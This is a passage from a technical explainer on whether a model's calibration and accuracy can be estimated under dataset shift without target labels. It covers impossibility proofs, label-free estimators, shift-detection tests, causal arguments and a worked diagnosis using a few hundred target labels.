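More unlabelled data would only give a more precise estimate of how often each input and score occurs in the target, which the proof already assumes the developer knows exactly. Unlabelled data can still be valuable when combined with assumptions. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* describes settings where a learner needs few labelled source examples because it gets most of its information from unlabelled target examples, but these settings require strong assumptions about how the source and target are related.

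A map that uses the whole question and answer instead of only the score fails too, because the questions and answers are also identical in the two targets. Retraining the model may change its answers, but there is again a possible target where the new answers are all right and another where they are all wrong, and the unlabelled data fit both. Randomising the output doesn't help either. The inequality above holds for every q the procedure might draw, so the average errors in A and B still add up to at least 1/2.

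Afrin and Shihab also simulated a concept shift using real scores from 12 language models acting as judges. They kept the distribution of scores fixed and replaced the estimated rate of correct answers at each score, r, with 1 − r. Platt scaling fitted to the source had a Brier score of 0.314 on the target. Importance weighting gave 0.313 with estimated weights and 0.314 with exact ones. It made almost no difference because each score was as common in the target as in the source. All three results were worse than the Brier score of 0.25 from always predicting 0.5, which ignores the judges' scores.

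The proof still holds if a developer looks up how many members NATO has now, because checking the model's answer against the current list produces a target label. Changes in the inputs can also hint that an answer is out of date, such as when users start to mention Finland more often in questions about NATO. But to use the hint, the developer must assume that new topics in the questions indicate which old answers have become wrong, and unlabelled data cannot confirm this assumption.

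### Accuracy is no easier to estimate

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that estimating only the model's overall accuracy in the target is no easier in general. When a developer knows the source distribution and the target's input distribution exactly, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave just one possibility for P(Y | X) in the target.

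One direction is simple. If P(Y | X) is known, averaging it over the target's inputs gives the accuracy of any classifier. For the other direction, suppose two versions of P(Y | X) are both possible. Garg and colleagues construct a classifier that predicts class 0 wherever the first version gives class 1 a higher probability than the second does, and class 1 wherever it gives a lower one. For example, take two equally common inputs:

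| Input | P(class 1), first version | P(class 1), second version | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.6 | Class 0 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.6 | Class 1 |

Under the first version, the classifier is wrong 80% of the time on the first input and 60% on the second, for an average error rate of 70%. Under the second version, the average error rate is 50%. Both versions are compatible with the same data, so the data can't determine this classifier's accuracy.

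The proposition is about arbitrary classifiers, so particular classifiers can be exceptions. For example, a classifier that always predicts class 1 is wrong 40% of the time under both versions, because the differences between them cancel out. Calibration has similar exceptions, because the correct map depends only on the average of P(C=1 | X) at each score.

Steinhardt and Liang (2016) noted in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* that a model's error cannot be estimated without either labels or assumptions, since the labels could depend on the inputs in any way. They imagine a model that learns to tell images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1, after which people swap the meanings of the two digits. The images stay the same, so no amount of unlabelled data could reveal the swap.

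Steinhardt and Liang's method assumes that the input has three parts that are independent once the class is known. The rate at which predictions from these parts agree then contains information about accuracy. Suppose there are two classes and each part's prediction is right 80% of the time for either class. Two parts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. But predictions that are right 20% of the time agree just as often. The method resolves this ambiguity by choosing the matching of predictions to classes with the lowest error, so its estimate would be far too optimistic if the two class labels were swapped.

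*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves related limits on training classifiers. Its theorems aren't about concept shift, and they hold even when P(Y | X) stays fixed. In one example, the inputs are closely spaced points on a line. The points alternate between class 0 points that occur only in the source and class 1 points that occur only in the target. Any stretch of the line contains nearly equal shares of the source points and the target points. P(Y | X) never changes because no point occurs in both settings. Yet the best cut-off rule for the source is wrong about almost every point in the target.

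Free-form questions have the same problem because the same wording rarely occurs twice, so the developer must also assume that similar questions have similar chances of a correct answer. Ben-David and colleagues also show that two tasks can have the same training data even though importance weighting greatly improves the result in one and makes it much worse in the other.

### Harmless concept shifts

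The impossibility proof shows that some concept shifts are beyond repair, but others don't damage the map at all. Let η(x) be the probability of a correct answer on input x, as in the section on covariate shift. The change in the true rate at a score has two parts:

P_target(C=1 | s) − P_source(C=1 | s)
= { E_target[η_source | s] − E_source[η_source | s] } + E_target[η_target − η_source | s]

The part in braces comes from a change in the mix of inputs. The last term is the concept shift, averaged over the target inputs with score s. If the mix stays the same, the map transfers whenever this average is zero, even if η changes for every input.

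For example, suppose two equally common types of question both have a score of 0.7:

| | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First type | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second type | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Both together | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Every question's chance of a correct answer has changed by 0.3, but a map that outputs 0.7 is still perfectly calibrated. A map that distinguished the two types in the source would output 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. It would be more informative in the source, but its calibration error in the target would be 0.3.

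Changes in facts are unlikely to cancel out like this. A model learns the facts of its time, so later changes mostly turn right answers into wrong ones. A wrong answer can also become right after the developer fits the map, as "31" did for the NATO question, but few models would have given that answer in 2022.

### A limit on the harm

A small concept shift can do only limited damage on average. Let r_source(s) and r_target(s) be the two reliability functions and g(s) the map's output. For any map, the target calibration error is at most

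E_target| r_target(S) − g(S) |

because merging scores into one output can only make gaps cancel. The gap r_target − g is the sum of r_target − r_source and r_source − g. By the triangle inequality, its average size is at most

E_target| r_source(S) − g(S) | + E_target| r_target(S) − r_source(S) |

The first term is the map's error against the source's reliability function, and the second is the average change in that function. Both use the target's score frequencies. The developer can estimate the first term from labelled source data and unlabelled target scores, but the second is unknown without target labels.

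Suppose the first term is 0.02, the target has the same mix of questions as the source, and 3% of the answers have become wrong because the facts changed. The reliability function then falls by 0.03 on average, so the target calibration error is at most 0.05.

The error at a particular score can be much larger. If 10% of all answers score 0.9, and all of these newly wrong answers are among them, the fraction of correct answers at that score would fall from 0.90 to 0.60. This is plausible because a model is often most confident about facts that were well established when it was trained. A developer who accepts only high-scoring answers would then suffer most of the harm.

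*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a similar bound on the error rate of a classifier trained only on source data. That bound has one term for the average change in the outcome probabilities and another for the difference between the input distributions. The calibration bound has no separate term for the inputs because a change in the mix of inputs affects calibration through the reliability function.

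### Assuming a limit on the shift

The simplest extra assumption is that the rate of correct answers at each score has changed by at most some amount δ. If the old map matched the source's reliability function, its target error is then at most δ. If the old rates all lie between δ and 1 − δ, no label-free method can guarantee a smaller error, so in terms of guaranteed error the developer may as well keep the old map. Every rate could have risen or fallen by δ, so the possible accuracies span 2δ, and any single estimate must be at least δ from one end of that range.

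An assumption about the direction of the change is more useful. If rates can only have fallen, by at most 0.10, the developer can subtract 0.05 from every output. This reduces the largest possible error from 0.10 to 0.05, provided that no rate was originally below 0.10. But if nothing has changed, the subtraction creates an error of 0.05. The limit of 0.10 must also come from outside the unlabelled data, for instance from experience of how quickly answers in the field go out of date.

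### Sparse joint shift

Other assumptions allow larger changes but restrict their form. In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) assume that only the outcome and a few input features have shifted, and that the distribution of the other features given the outcome and the shifted features stays the same. They call this sparse joint shift.

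In one experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted whether a person would test positive for COVID-19. In the source data, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive. To imitate a new variant, they raised the rate in the target data to 50% for younger people and 80% for older people. This changes the probability of a positive test for people with the same age and symptoms, so it is a concept shift.

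Within each age group, however, the shift is ordinary label shift. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of positive cases and 20% of negative ones in both groups. If it flags 55% of younger people and 76% of older people in the target, the equation from the section on label shift gives positive shares of 50% and 80%. The developer can then weight the source examples by age and outcome and refit the map. Chen and colleagues' method must also identify which feature shifted.

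They used their weights to estimate how much the classifier's accuracy had changed. The true difference between source and target was 15.5 percentage points, and their estimate was 16.7. A method that assumed label shift estimated 26.3, and one that assumed covariate shift estimated 1.6. They also tested two versions of the method on real differences between US states and between years. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) of the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points:

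| Prediction task | Sparse joint shift, two versions | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, between states | 2.9 and 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income, between states | 1.9 and 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance, between years | 1.7 and 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The wider assumption makes the method perform worse when a narrower one is true. Under pure label shift, it was slightly worse than the method designed for label shift.

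Chen and colleagues prove that the target distribution is identifiable if the unshifted features differ enough between outcomes. Specifically, for every possible choice of shifted features, the distributions of the remaining features under each outcome must be linearly independent. This condition fails if more than half of the features may have shifted, because there may then be no unshifted features left to compare.

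The method suits tables with separate columns for features such as age and location, which free-form text lacks. Even with such columns, changed facts would violate the sparse joint shift assumption. When the outcome is correctness, that assumption requires wrong answers in the target to resemble earlier wrong answers, except in the few features that shifted. The answer "30" to the NATO question is now wrong, but it looks exactly like a correct answer from 2022.

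### Factorizable joint shift

Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, analyses a combination of covariate shift and label shift. The target distribution is the source distribution multiplied by one factor that depends only on the input and another that depends only on the outcome:

P_target(x, c) = a(x)·b(c)·P_source(x, c)

With b constant this is covariate shift, and with a constant it is label shift. Dividing the formula for c = 1 by the formula for c = 0 cancels a(x), so the odds of a correct answer change by the same constant for every input:

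odds_target(x) = k·odds_source(x), where k = b(1)/b(0)

The developer now lacks only one number, k, to calculate the correct probabilities. But Tasche points out that this assumption alone is not enough to identify the shift from unlabelled data. For any value of k, some choice of a(x) reproduces the distribution of the target's inputs exactly. If no input is certain to be answered correctly or incorrectly, a very small k makes nearly every answer wrong and a very large k makes nearly every answer right. The possible accuracies still range from almost 0 to almost 1, so the smallest error anyone can guarantee is still 1/2.

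Knowing the overall accuracy in the target solves the problem. Suppose half of the target's inputs have a source probability of 0.9 and half have 0.6, and the developer knows that accuracy in the target is 0.5. The odds of 9 and 1.5 become 9k and 1.5k, so k must satisfy

½·[9k/(1 + 9k)] + ½·[1.5k/(1 + 1.5k)] = 0.5

The solution is k = 0.27, which gives probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29. It is the only solution because the left side rises steadily with k. But the developer would usually need target labels to learn the accuracy, though fewer than to fit a new map.

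Tasche also considers requiring a(X) to average 1 within each outcome in the source, a constraint that needs no target labels. The factor b is then the ratio of the outcome's frequency in the target to its frequency in the source, which a version of the EM method can estimate. Tasche warns that such a solution does not always exist. Unlabelled data also cannot show that the constraint is true.

Factorizable joint shift would also describe changing facts poorly. When Finland joined NATO, the odds that "30" was the right answer to a question about the number of NATO members fell to zero, but the odds for a question about the capital of France did not change.

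### Why label-free methods often work in experiments

Many published methods predict a model's accuracy on new data without labels, and some do so very well. One is average thresholded confidence (ATC), proposed by Garg and colleagues. ATC sets a threshold so that the share of source examples scoring above it equals the model's source accuracy. It then estimates target accuracy as the share of target examples scoring above the same threshold. For example, if source accuracy is 80%, the threshold is set so that 80% of source scores exceed it. If 65% of target scores exceed it, the estimated target accuracy is 65%.

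The estimate is correct when the number of mistakes above the threshold equals the number of correct answers below it. The choice of threshold makes these numbers equal in the source, and the method implicitly assumes that they remain equal in the target.

Garg and colleagues compared ATC with averaging the model's confidence after temperature scaling on the source. The table shows the mean absolute error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points. Living-17 contains photographs of living things, and its new subpopulations are kinds missing from the training data.

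| Target | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| New versions of ImageNet | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, same subpopulations | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subpopulations | 26.1 | 11.4 |

The middle column also gives a lower bound on calibration error, which is never smaller than the gap between accuracy and average confidence. With the source-fitted temperatures, calibration error averaged at least 26 points on the new subpopulations.

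Many of the tests in this comparison use shifts that don't change what the labels mean. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and a model is often both less confident and less accurate on it. Success on such tests is good evidence that ATC can handle shifts in which confidence falls along with accuracy. Garg and colleagues also construct a simple case where ATC fails, using artificial data with one reliable feature and one misleading feature. ATC's estimates stay accurate however often the misleading feature is wrong, but it overestimates accuracy if the reliable feature's range shrinks in the target data.

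Labels from earlier targets can replace some of the assumptions, as long as new shifts resemble the old ones. Garg and colleagues tested a method that estimates accuracy from the drop in average confidence, and its error was 24.4 points on new subpopulations of Living-17. Adjusting the method with labelled data from shifts within familiar subpopulations reduced the error to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was 10.2 points without adjustment.

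Neither method would detect the change in the NATO answer. The score is still 0.9, so both would estimate the same accuracy as before, even if every fact in the test set had changed.

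## Can the type of shift be identified without target labels?

Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift call for different responses, so a developer without target labels would still like to identify the type of shift. Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out a type, but they can't show which of the remaining types has occurred.

### One change, two explanations

Suppose a model predicts whether a patient has a disease from whether they have no cough (input x1) or a cough (input x2). In the source, half of the patients are sick. Input x1 occurs in 80% of healthy patients and 20% of sick ones. It therefore makes up 50% of all inputs, and a patient with x1 has a 0.2 probability of being sick.

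In the target, x1 makes up only 32% of the inputs. This could be covariate shift: more people with coughs visit the clinic, but the probability of disease is the same as before for people with a cough and for people without one. It could also be label shift: the disease has spread, but it causes coughs as often as before. The share of sick patients, q, must then satisfy

0.2q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.32

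so q = 0.8. Patients who are sick and have input x1 make up 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the total, which is half of all patients with x1.

| | Source | Target if covariate shift | Target if label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs that are x1 | 50% | 32% | 32% |
| Share of patients who are sick | 50% | 61% | 80% |
| Probability of disease given x1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Probability of disease given x2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

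Both explanations fit the unlabelled data exactly, and more of it would not distinguish them. If the developer keeps the old map but the shift is actually label shift, the calibration error is 0.32 × 0.30 + 0.68 × 0.14 = 0.19. The error is the same if the developer corrects for label shift but the shift is actually covariate shift.

Garg and colleagues use a continuous version of this example, with one bell curve of inputs for each class, to show that no single method can estimate a model's accuracy under both types of shift. They also state that every classifier has different error rates under the two explanations. One exception is a classifier that predicts disease whenever the patient coughs, which is right 80% of the time in both target columns above. The correct probabilities of disease still depend on the type of shift.

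The shift may also be a mixture of the two. Under factorizable joint shift, the combination of covariate and label shift from the previous section, the odds of disease are multiplied by the same constant k for every input. In this example, k = 1 is pure covariate shift and k = 4 is pure label shift. Intermediate values fit the same unlabelled data. For example, k = 2 gives disease probabilities of 0.33 for x1 and 0.89 for x2. Tasche notes that researchers have criticised the two pure assumptions as insufficient for common tasks, so such mixtures matter in practice.

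### What unlabelled data can rule out

Some assumptions restrict what the target's inputs can look like, and others do not:

| Assumption | Unlabelled target data that would refute it |
|---|---|
| No shift | Any change in the distribution of inputs |
| Label shift | Inputs that fit no mix of the source's classes |
| Subpopulation shift | Inputs that fit no mix of the source's groups |
| Covariate shift | None, if every target input also occurs in the source |
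| Concept shift | None |

Under label shift, x1 must make up between 20% of the target's inputs (if everyone is sick) and 80% (if everyone is healthy). If its share were 90%, no mix of sick and healthy patients from the source could produce it, so the shift could not be label shift.

Label shift is easier to refute when there are more than two possible inputs or scores. In the earlier example where accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, 40% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones had a score of 0.8. Under label shift in correctness, 40% of the target's answers must also have that score, whatever the accuracy. A share of 30% in a large target sample would refute label shift.

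Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, developed a formal test of this kind for two classes:

1. Estimate the distribution of scores within each class from labelled source data.
2. Find the mix of the two distributions that comes closest to the target's scores, and measure the remaining gap.
3. Simulate many datasets of the same size in which label shift holds, and measure the gap in each.
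4. Reject label shift if the real gap is larger than nearly all the simulated ones.

Passing the test does not prove label shift. Suppose smoke from a wildfire makes healthy people cough as often as sick ones, so that 80% of each group have a cough. Then x1 makes up 20% of the inputs, however many people are sick. Label shift would produce the same proportion if everyone were sick, so the test would pass, and a developer who trusted the result would greatly overestimate how common the disease is. Vaz and colleagues describe the general form of this failure, in which both target classes look like one of the source classes. In their simulations, the test was good at detecting violations of label shift except near such cases.

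Vaz and colleagues also warn that some tests for label shift are not designed to identify the type of shift. For instance, the test that Lipton and colleagues propose assumes that any shift is label shift, and compares the model's predictions in the source and target to detect whether the class shares have changed. A significant result is therefore not evidence for label shift over other types of shift.

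The mixing argument also applies to subpopulation shift, with groups in place of classes. In the homework service, 30% of university students' questions and 60% of schoolchildren's questions have a score of 0.9, so the share for any mix of the two groups must be between 30% and 60%. A share of 70% would mean that something other than the balance between these groups had changed.

Covariate shift places no such limit on the inputs. If every target input also occurs in the source, giving each one its source outcome probability produces a distribution that satisfies covariate shift and matches the unlabelled data perfectly. Unlabelled data can reveal that some target inputs are missing from the source, but this shows only that the source has no outcome probabilities for them. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) notes that nobody can check the assumption without labels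 from both settings, so nobody can predict how well a method based on it will work on a given dataset.

Concept shift is compatible with any unlabelled data, even data identical to the source's, as the proof with two indistinguishable targets showed.

Adding a few labels doesn't necessarily remove the need for assumptions. In *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026) combine small labelled samples with larger unlabelled ones in a single test. A rejection shows only that the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes has changed. They assume label shift to attribute the change to outcome frequencies, and a fixed input distribution to attribute it to P(Y | X).

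### Three tests for a change in the inputs

Developers usually begin by testing whether the inputs have changed at all, a standard statistical problem for which three tests are common. By contrast, *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) describes label shift as detectable without target labels only under some conditions.

The simplest test compares the model's scores in the source and the target. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest difference, across all scores, between the shares of source and target answers at or below a given score. In the example where accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, this difference is 0.075, which is significant at the 5% level with 1,000 answers from each setting but not with 500. A model with several classes gives a probability for each, so the developer tests each class separately and uses a stricter threshold to limit false alarms.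 With ten classes, the developer detects a shift only if at least one test is significant at the 0.5% level.

The second test compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent each input. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is

MMD² = (average similarity within the source) + (average similarity within the target) − 2 × (average similarity between source and target)

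where similarity is close to 1 for nearly identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. If both settings have the same distribution, all three averages should be about equal and the total about zero. To judge whether a positive value could be chance, the developer pools the inputs, repeatedly divides them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and recalculates the measure each time.

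For the third test, the developer trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, using half of the data from each setting. If there is no shift, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time on the held-out half. With 200 held-out inputs, 116 correct guesses would be significant at the 5% level. The developer can also inspect the inputs that the classifier rates as most typical of the target.

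Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They simulated shifts by adding noise, rotating images, removing images from one class and making other changes. The table gives the share of shifts that each test detected:

| Test | 100 target images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
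| Embeddings from an untrained network | 43% | 61% | – |
| Source-versus-target classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The classifier did badly with small samples, partly because it could use only half of the data for the final test. Removing images from one class, which is a label shift, was among the hardest changes to detect. The test on class probabilities detected it 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% of the time with 10,000.

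A detected shift may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the standard training and test sets of the MNIST digits, which researchers had treated as randomly divided. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right, which did not harm the classifier. The test on scores can also miss a harmful shift. In the example from the section on covariate shift, accuracy fell when type B questions replaced type A questions, but the scores stayed the same, so only a test on the questions themselves could have detected the change.

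### Checking the overlap between source and target

The source-versus-target classifier also provides the importance weights for correcting covariate shift, and these weights indicate how much the source and target data overlap. A common check is the effective sample size, which measures how much information a weighted sample retains. A low value means the correction relies on a few source examples.

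A high effective sample size can be misleading because it measures only how even the weights are. If the classifier separates the settings perfectly, every source example may get the same tiny weight, such as 0.01. The effective sample size then equals the full sample size, even though the source examples hardly resemble the target.

This happened when Afrin and Shihab applied the method to language tasks, using classifiers based on the words and word pairs in each question. The median AUROC for telling source from target was 1.0, which indicates no overlap, but the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24 after they capped the largest weights and rescaled the rest to average 1. Part of the separation could be memorisation, since each classifier learned from only 24 source and 16 target questions, and they computed the weights on the same data. But the tasks included mathematics problems,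 computer programming and dialogue summaries, which have very different vocabularies.

The average weight before rescaling is a useful additional check. With exact weights, it equals the share of the target covered by the source:

E_source[w(X)] = Σ P_source(x) · P_target(x)/P_source(x) = Σ P_target(x)

where the sums run over the inputs that occur in the source. An average of 1 means complete coverage, and an average of 0.01 means that 99% of the target lies outside the source. Estimated weights are less reliable, but an average far below 1 is still a warning.

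To find out why the weighted correction failed on these tasks, Afrin and Shihab also simulated a covariate shift in which weighting was guaranteed to help. Their estimated weights reduced the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, nearly the same as the 0.257 from exact weights. The method therefore worked in the simulation, and they attribute its failure on the real tasks to the lack of overlap between the questions' words. They make no claim about other ways of representing the questions.

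### An automatic procedure for medical images

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, combine several of these tests into a procedure that names the type of shift. It distinguishes prevalence shift (label shift in a disease), covariate shift and a mixture of both:

1. Compare the model's class probabilities and the image embeddings in the source and target. If neither differs significantly, report no shift.
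2. Otherwise, estimate the target's class proportions from the model's predictions, using a method designed for label shift.
3. Resample the source images to match these proportions.
4. Compare the embeddings again. If they no longer differ significantly, report prevalence shift.
5. If they still differ, compare the class probabilities again. If these differed before the resampling but no longer do, report a mixed shift. Otherwise, report covariate shift.

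The procedure compares both class probabilities and embeddings because each comparison misses shifts that the other detects. Comparing class probabilities was much better at detecting changes in disease frequency, but it detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients. With 250 target mammography exams, it detected only 25% of scanner changes, while comparing embeddings detected at least 80% for nearly all the embeddings tested. The best embeddings came from networks trained without labels, even when the training images were ordinary photographs. With 1,000 target images, the combined test detected over 80% of nearly every kind of shift. Its false alarm rate was close to the intended 5%, but somewhat higher on mammograms.

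Roschewitz and colleagues evaluated the procedure on two collections of chest X-rays, a collection of mammograms from six scanners, and retinal photographs from three sources. They created shifts by changing the proportions of patients with the disease, women, scanners or image sources, and repeated each test 200 times. These are the average rates of correct identification:

| Shift | Target images | Identified correctly |
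|---|---|---|
| Disease or class frequency | 500 | 85% |
| Disease or class frequency | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or image source | 500 (250 exams for mammograms) | 89% |
| Mixed | 1,000 | 85% |

The procedure's accuracy varied widely when two shifts occurred together. It was always right when disease frequency and image source changed in the retinal photographs, but right only 77% of the time when disease frequency and scanner changed in one of the X-ray collections.

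These rates do not contradict the x1 example, because the procedure effectively assumes label shift whenever label shift fits the data. For x1, it would estimate that 80% of the target's patients are sick and resample the source to match. The share of x1 would then be the same in both, so the procedure would report prevalence shift even if the true shift were covariate shift. Assuming label shift is more reasonable for images, because a new scanner is unlikely to change 32 summary features of each image in exactly the way that more disease would. But it is still an assumption about which changes are likely, and the rates depend on which shifts Roschewitz and colleagues simulated.

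With small samples, the second test on embeddings may also be too weak to detect a subtle covariate shift that remains after resampling. The procedure then treats the samples as matched and reports prevalence shift.

The procedure doesn't consider concept shift. If doctors changed the definition of the disease but the images stayed the same, it would report no shift. A report of covariate shift doesn't rule out concept shift either. It means only that the test on embeddings found no change in class proportions that would explain the difference. The test doesn't check whether P(Y | X) has changed, so a developer can't take the result as proof that importance weighting will work.

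The paper's background section also misprints the definition of label shift, giving P(Y | X) as the fixed quantity instead of P(X | Y). The procedure follows the correct definition, since resampling by class leaves P(X | Y) unchanged.

### Evidence from causes

When unlabelled data cannot identify the type of shift, knowing what caused the change can help. For the clinic, reports of an outbreak would suggest label shift, and a new referral policy for patients with coughs would suggest covariate shift.

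The direction of cause and effect can provide more general evidence, as van Amsterdam (2025), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, argues for medical prediction. Case mix is the mix of patients that a clinic sees. Van Amsterdam defines a change in case mix as a change in how often the causes occur, while the process by which causes produce effects stays the same. The consequences depend on which side of this process the model predicts:

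- **From causes to effects:** a model might predict heart attacks over the next ten years from age and diabetes. A diabetes clinic has a different mix of patients from a general practice, but patients with the same risk factors should have the same risk. This is covariate shift, so a model with the right probability for each patient stays calibrated.
- **From effects to causes:** a model might diagnose a stroke from a brain scan. A specialist centre sees more strokes, but a stroke should look the same on a scan. This is label shift, so AUROC stays the same and calibration changes.

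In a third case, an unobserved cause influences both the input X and the outcome Y. Smoking, for example, causes both yellow fingers (X) and lung cancer (Y). If smoking becomes less common, both P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) can change.

The proof for the first case assumes pointwise correctness, which is stronger than the paper's own definition of calibration. A model that is calibrated but not pointwise correct can lose its calibration under covariate shift, as the type A and type B questions showed. Van Amsterdam acknowledges that average calibration can change if the model's error varies between inputs. The paper's simulation doesn't test this problem, because its input is a single number and patients with different inputs get different predictions. So a calibration map may not transfer even if the causal argument establishes covariate shift.

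Van Amsterdam tested the argument on data from a review of cardiovascular prediction models, which included 1,170 validations of 342 models in new settings. For each validation, van Amsterdam calculated the change in AUROC from the original study, divided by the original AUROC's distance from 0.5, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 counts as −20%. If the argument is right, these changes should vary more for prognostic models, which usually predict effects, than for diagnostic models, which usually predict causes. The variance was about 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic models (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1).

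This supports only half of the argument, because the review had no numerical data on calibration. The diagnostic evidence is also limited to 16 validations of 11 models. Van Amsterdam cautions that classifying models as prognostic or diagnostic may be too crude, since many diagnostic models also use causes of disease, such as age. Other reviews have found that the sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic models vary with how common the disease is, which would not happen under pure label shift.

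### Which direction does question answering resemble?

Whether an answer is correct depends on the question, the answer and the facts, so predicting correctness from the question and answer is closer to predicting an effect from its causes. This makes covariate shift a natural first assumption when new users ask different questions.

Covariate shift is most plausible when the input contains everything that decides correctness. The judges in Afrin and Shihab's study see the question, a reference answer and the candidate answer. Under a fixed marking rule, these almost determine whether the candidate is correct, so P(C | X) should hardly change between tasks. The main problem is then that few inputs from a new task resemble those in the source.

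Most deployed models have no reference answer in their input. Whether an answer is right also depends on facts such as NATO's membership or the user's country, which can change while the wording of the question stays the same. Van Amsterdam similarly warns that medical models can become miscalibrated when variables outside the model shift.

For a map that uses only the score, question answering is closer to the third case, with question difficulty in place of smoking. A change in difficulty can alter both P(C | S) and P(S | C), and then neither the old map nor an odds correction is reliable.

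The causal direction can also vary between questions to the same model. If a patient describes symptoms and asks what is wrong, the symptoms are effects of the disease. An outbreak would then cause label shift in the diagnosis, but not necessarily in correctness. If the patient asks how a drug will affect them, the model has to predict an effect from its cause.

When several explanations remain plausible, a developer can calculate the corrected map under each and see where they differ. In the clinic example, the probability for patients with a cough is 0.80 under covariate shift and 0.94 under label shift, while for patients without a cough it is 0.20 under covariate shift and 0.50 under label shift. If a decision would be the same at both values, the developer does not need to know which of the two shifts occurred. Otherwise, the developer needs target labels, and labels from patients without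 a cough would be the most useful.

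## What can a small set of target labels diagnose and repair?

A few hundred target labels can rule out explanations that fit the unlabelled data perfectly. With them, the developer can measure the rate of correct answers at each score and compare it with the rate expected under each type of shift.

### A diagnosis with 500 labels

Suppose a travel company's assistant answers questions about baggage and visas. The developer fitted a calibration map on 26,000 labelled source answers, enough to make sampling error in the source negligible. The map's outputs of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 matched the true rates there, and 75% of all answers were correct. Some months later, staff mark a random sample of 500 new answers:

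| Map's output | Answers | Correct | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 144 (72%) | 3 points |
| 0.7 | 150 | 87 (58%) | 4 points |
| 0.5 | 150 | 68 (45%) | 4 points |

Plotting these rates against the map's outputs gives the target's reliability curve. The 18-point gap at 0.9 is almost six standard errors, so the map has clearly failed there. The 5-point gap at 0.5 is about one standard error and could be chance.

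Next, the developer checks whether a single offset in the log-odds explains the whole curve, as it should under label shift in correctness. The log-odds fell by 1.25 at confidence 0.9, 0.52 at 0.7 and 0.19 at 0.5, each with a standard error of about 0.16. The best single offset is −0.65, which predicts correctness rates of 82%, 55% and 34%. If that offset were correct, fewer than one sample in 100,000 would deviate from it this much, so the developer can reject label shift.

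With only 50 labels in the same proportions, the standard errors would be three times as large and the single offset would usually pass this test, so passing it on a small sample is weak evidence for label shift. Even on a large sample, other shifts can produce a single offset. For example, factorizable joint shift does so whenever the score captures everything about the input that matters for correctness.

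AUROC provides a second test for label shift. It depends only on how scores are distributed among correct answers and among wrong ones. Label shift leaves both distributions unchanged, so AUROC must be the same in both settings, as Tasche (2025) derives in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*. In the travel example, AUROC falls from 0.73 to 0.63, with a standard error of about 0.025, so this test also rejects label shift.

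An unchanged AUROC would not confirm label shift. Suppose a new version of the model squares every score, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81. AUROC stays the same because the order of the answers does. But the distribution of scores among correct answers changes, which cannot happen under label shift, and the old map is wrong.

The developer then tests for covariate shift by reweighting the source answers. Visa questions have grown from 31% to 64%, so each source answer about visas gets a weight of 2.08 and each one about baggage 0.52. Among source answers with an output of 0.9, 80% were about baggage, with 92% correct, and 20% were about visas, with 82% correct. After weighting, the two topics count equally, and 87% of the answers are correct.

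| Map's output | Source | Source reweighted by topic | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 87% | 72% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 66% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 47% | 45% |

The new mix of topics explains most of the small gap at 0.5 but only three of the 18 points at 0.9. Splitting the answers by topic shows where the rest comes from:

| Map's output | Baggage: source, target | Visas: source, target |
|---|---|---|
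| 0.9 | 92%, 92% | 82%, 52% |
| 0.7 | 74%, 74% | 62%, 50% |
| 0.5 | 55%, 57% | 45%, 43% |

If only the proportions of the two topics had changed, the rates within each topic would have stayed the same. They did for baggage but not for visas. The developer can split the visa answers again by destination. Of the 100 with an output of 0.9, 40 concern one country, and only four of those (10%) are correct, compared with 85% in the source. Of the other 60, 48 (80%) are correct, the same rate as before.

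A developer who tries 20 such splits should expect about one to look significant at the 5% level by chance. A fall from 85% to 10% among 40 answers is far too large to explain that way.

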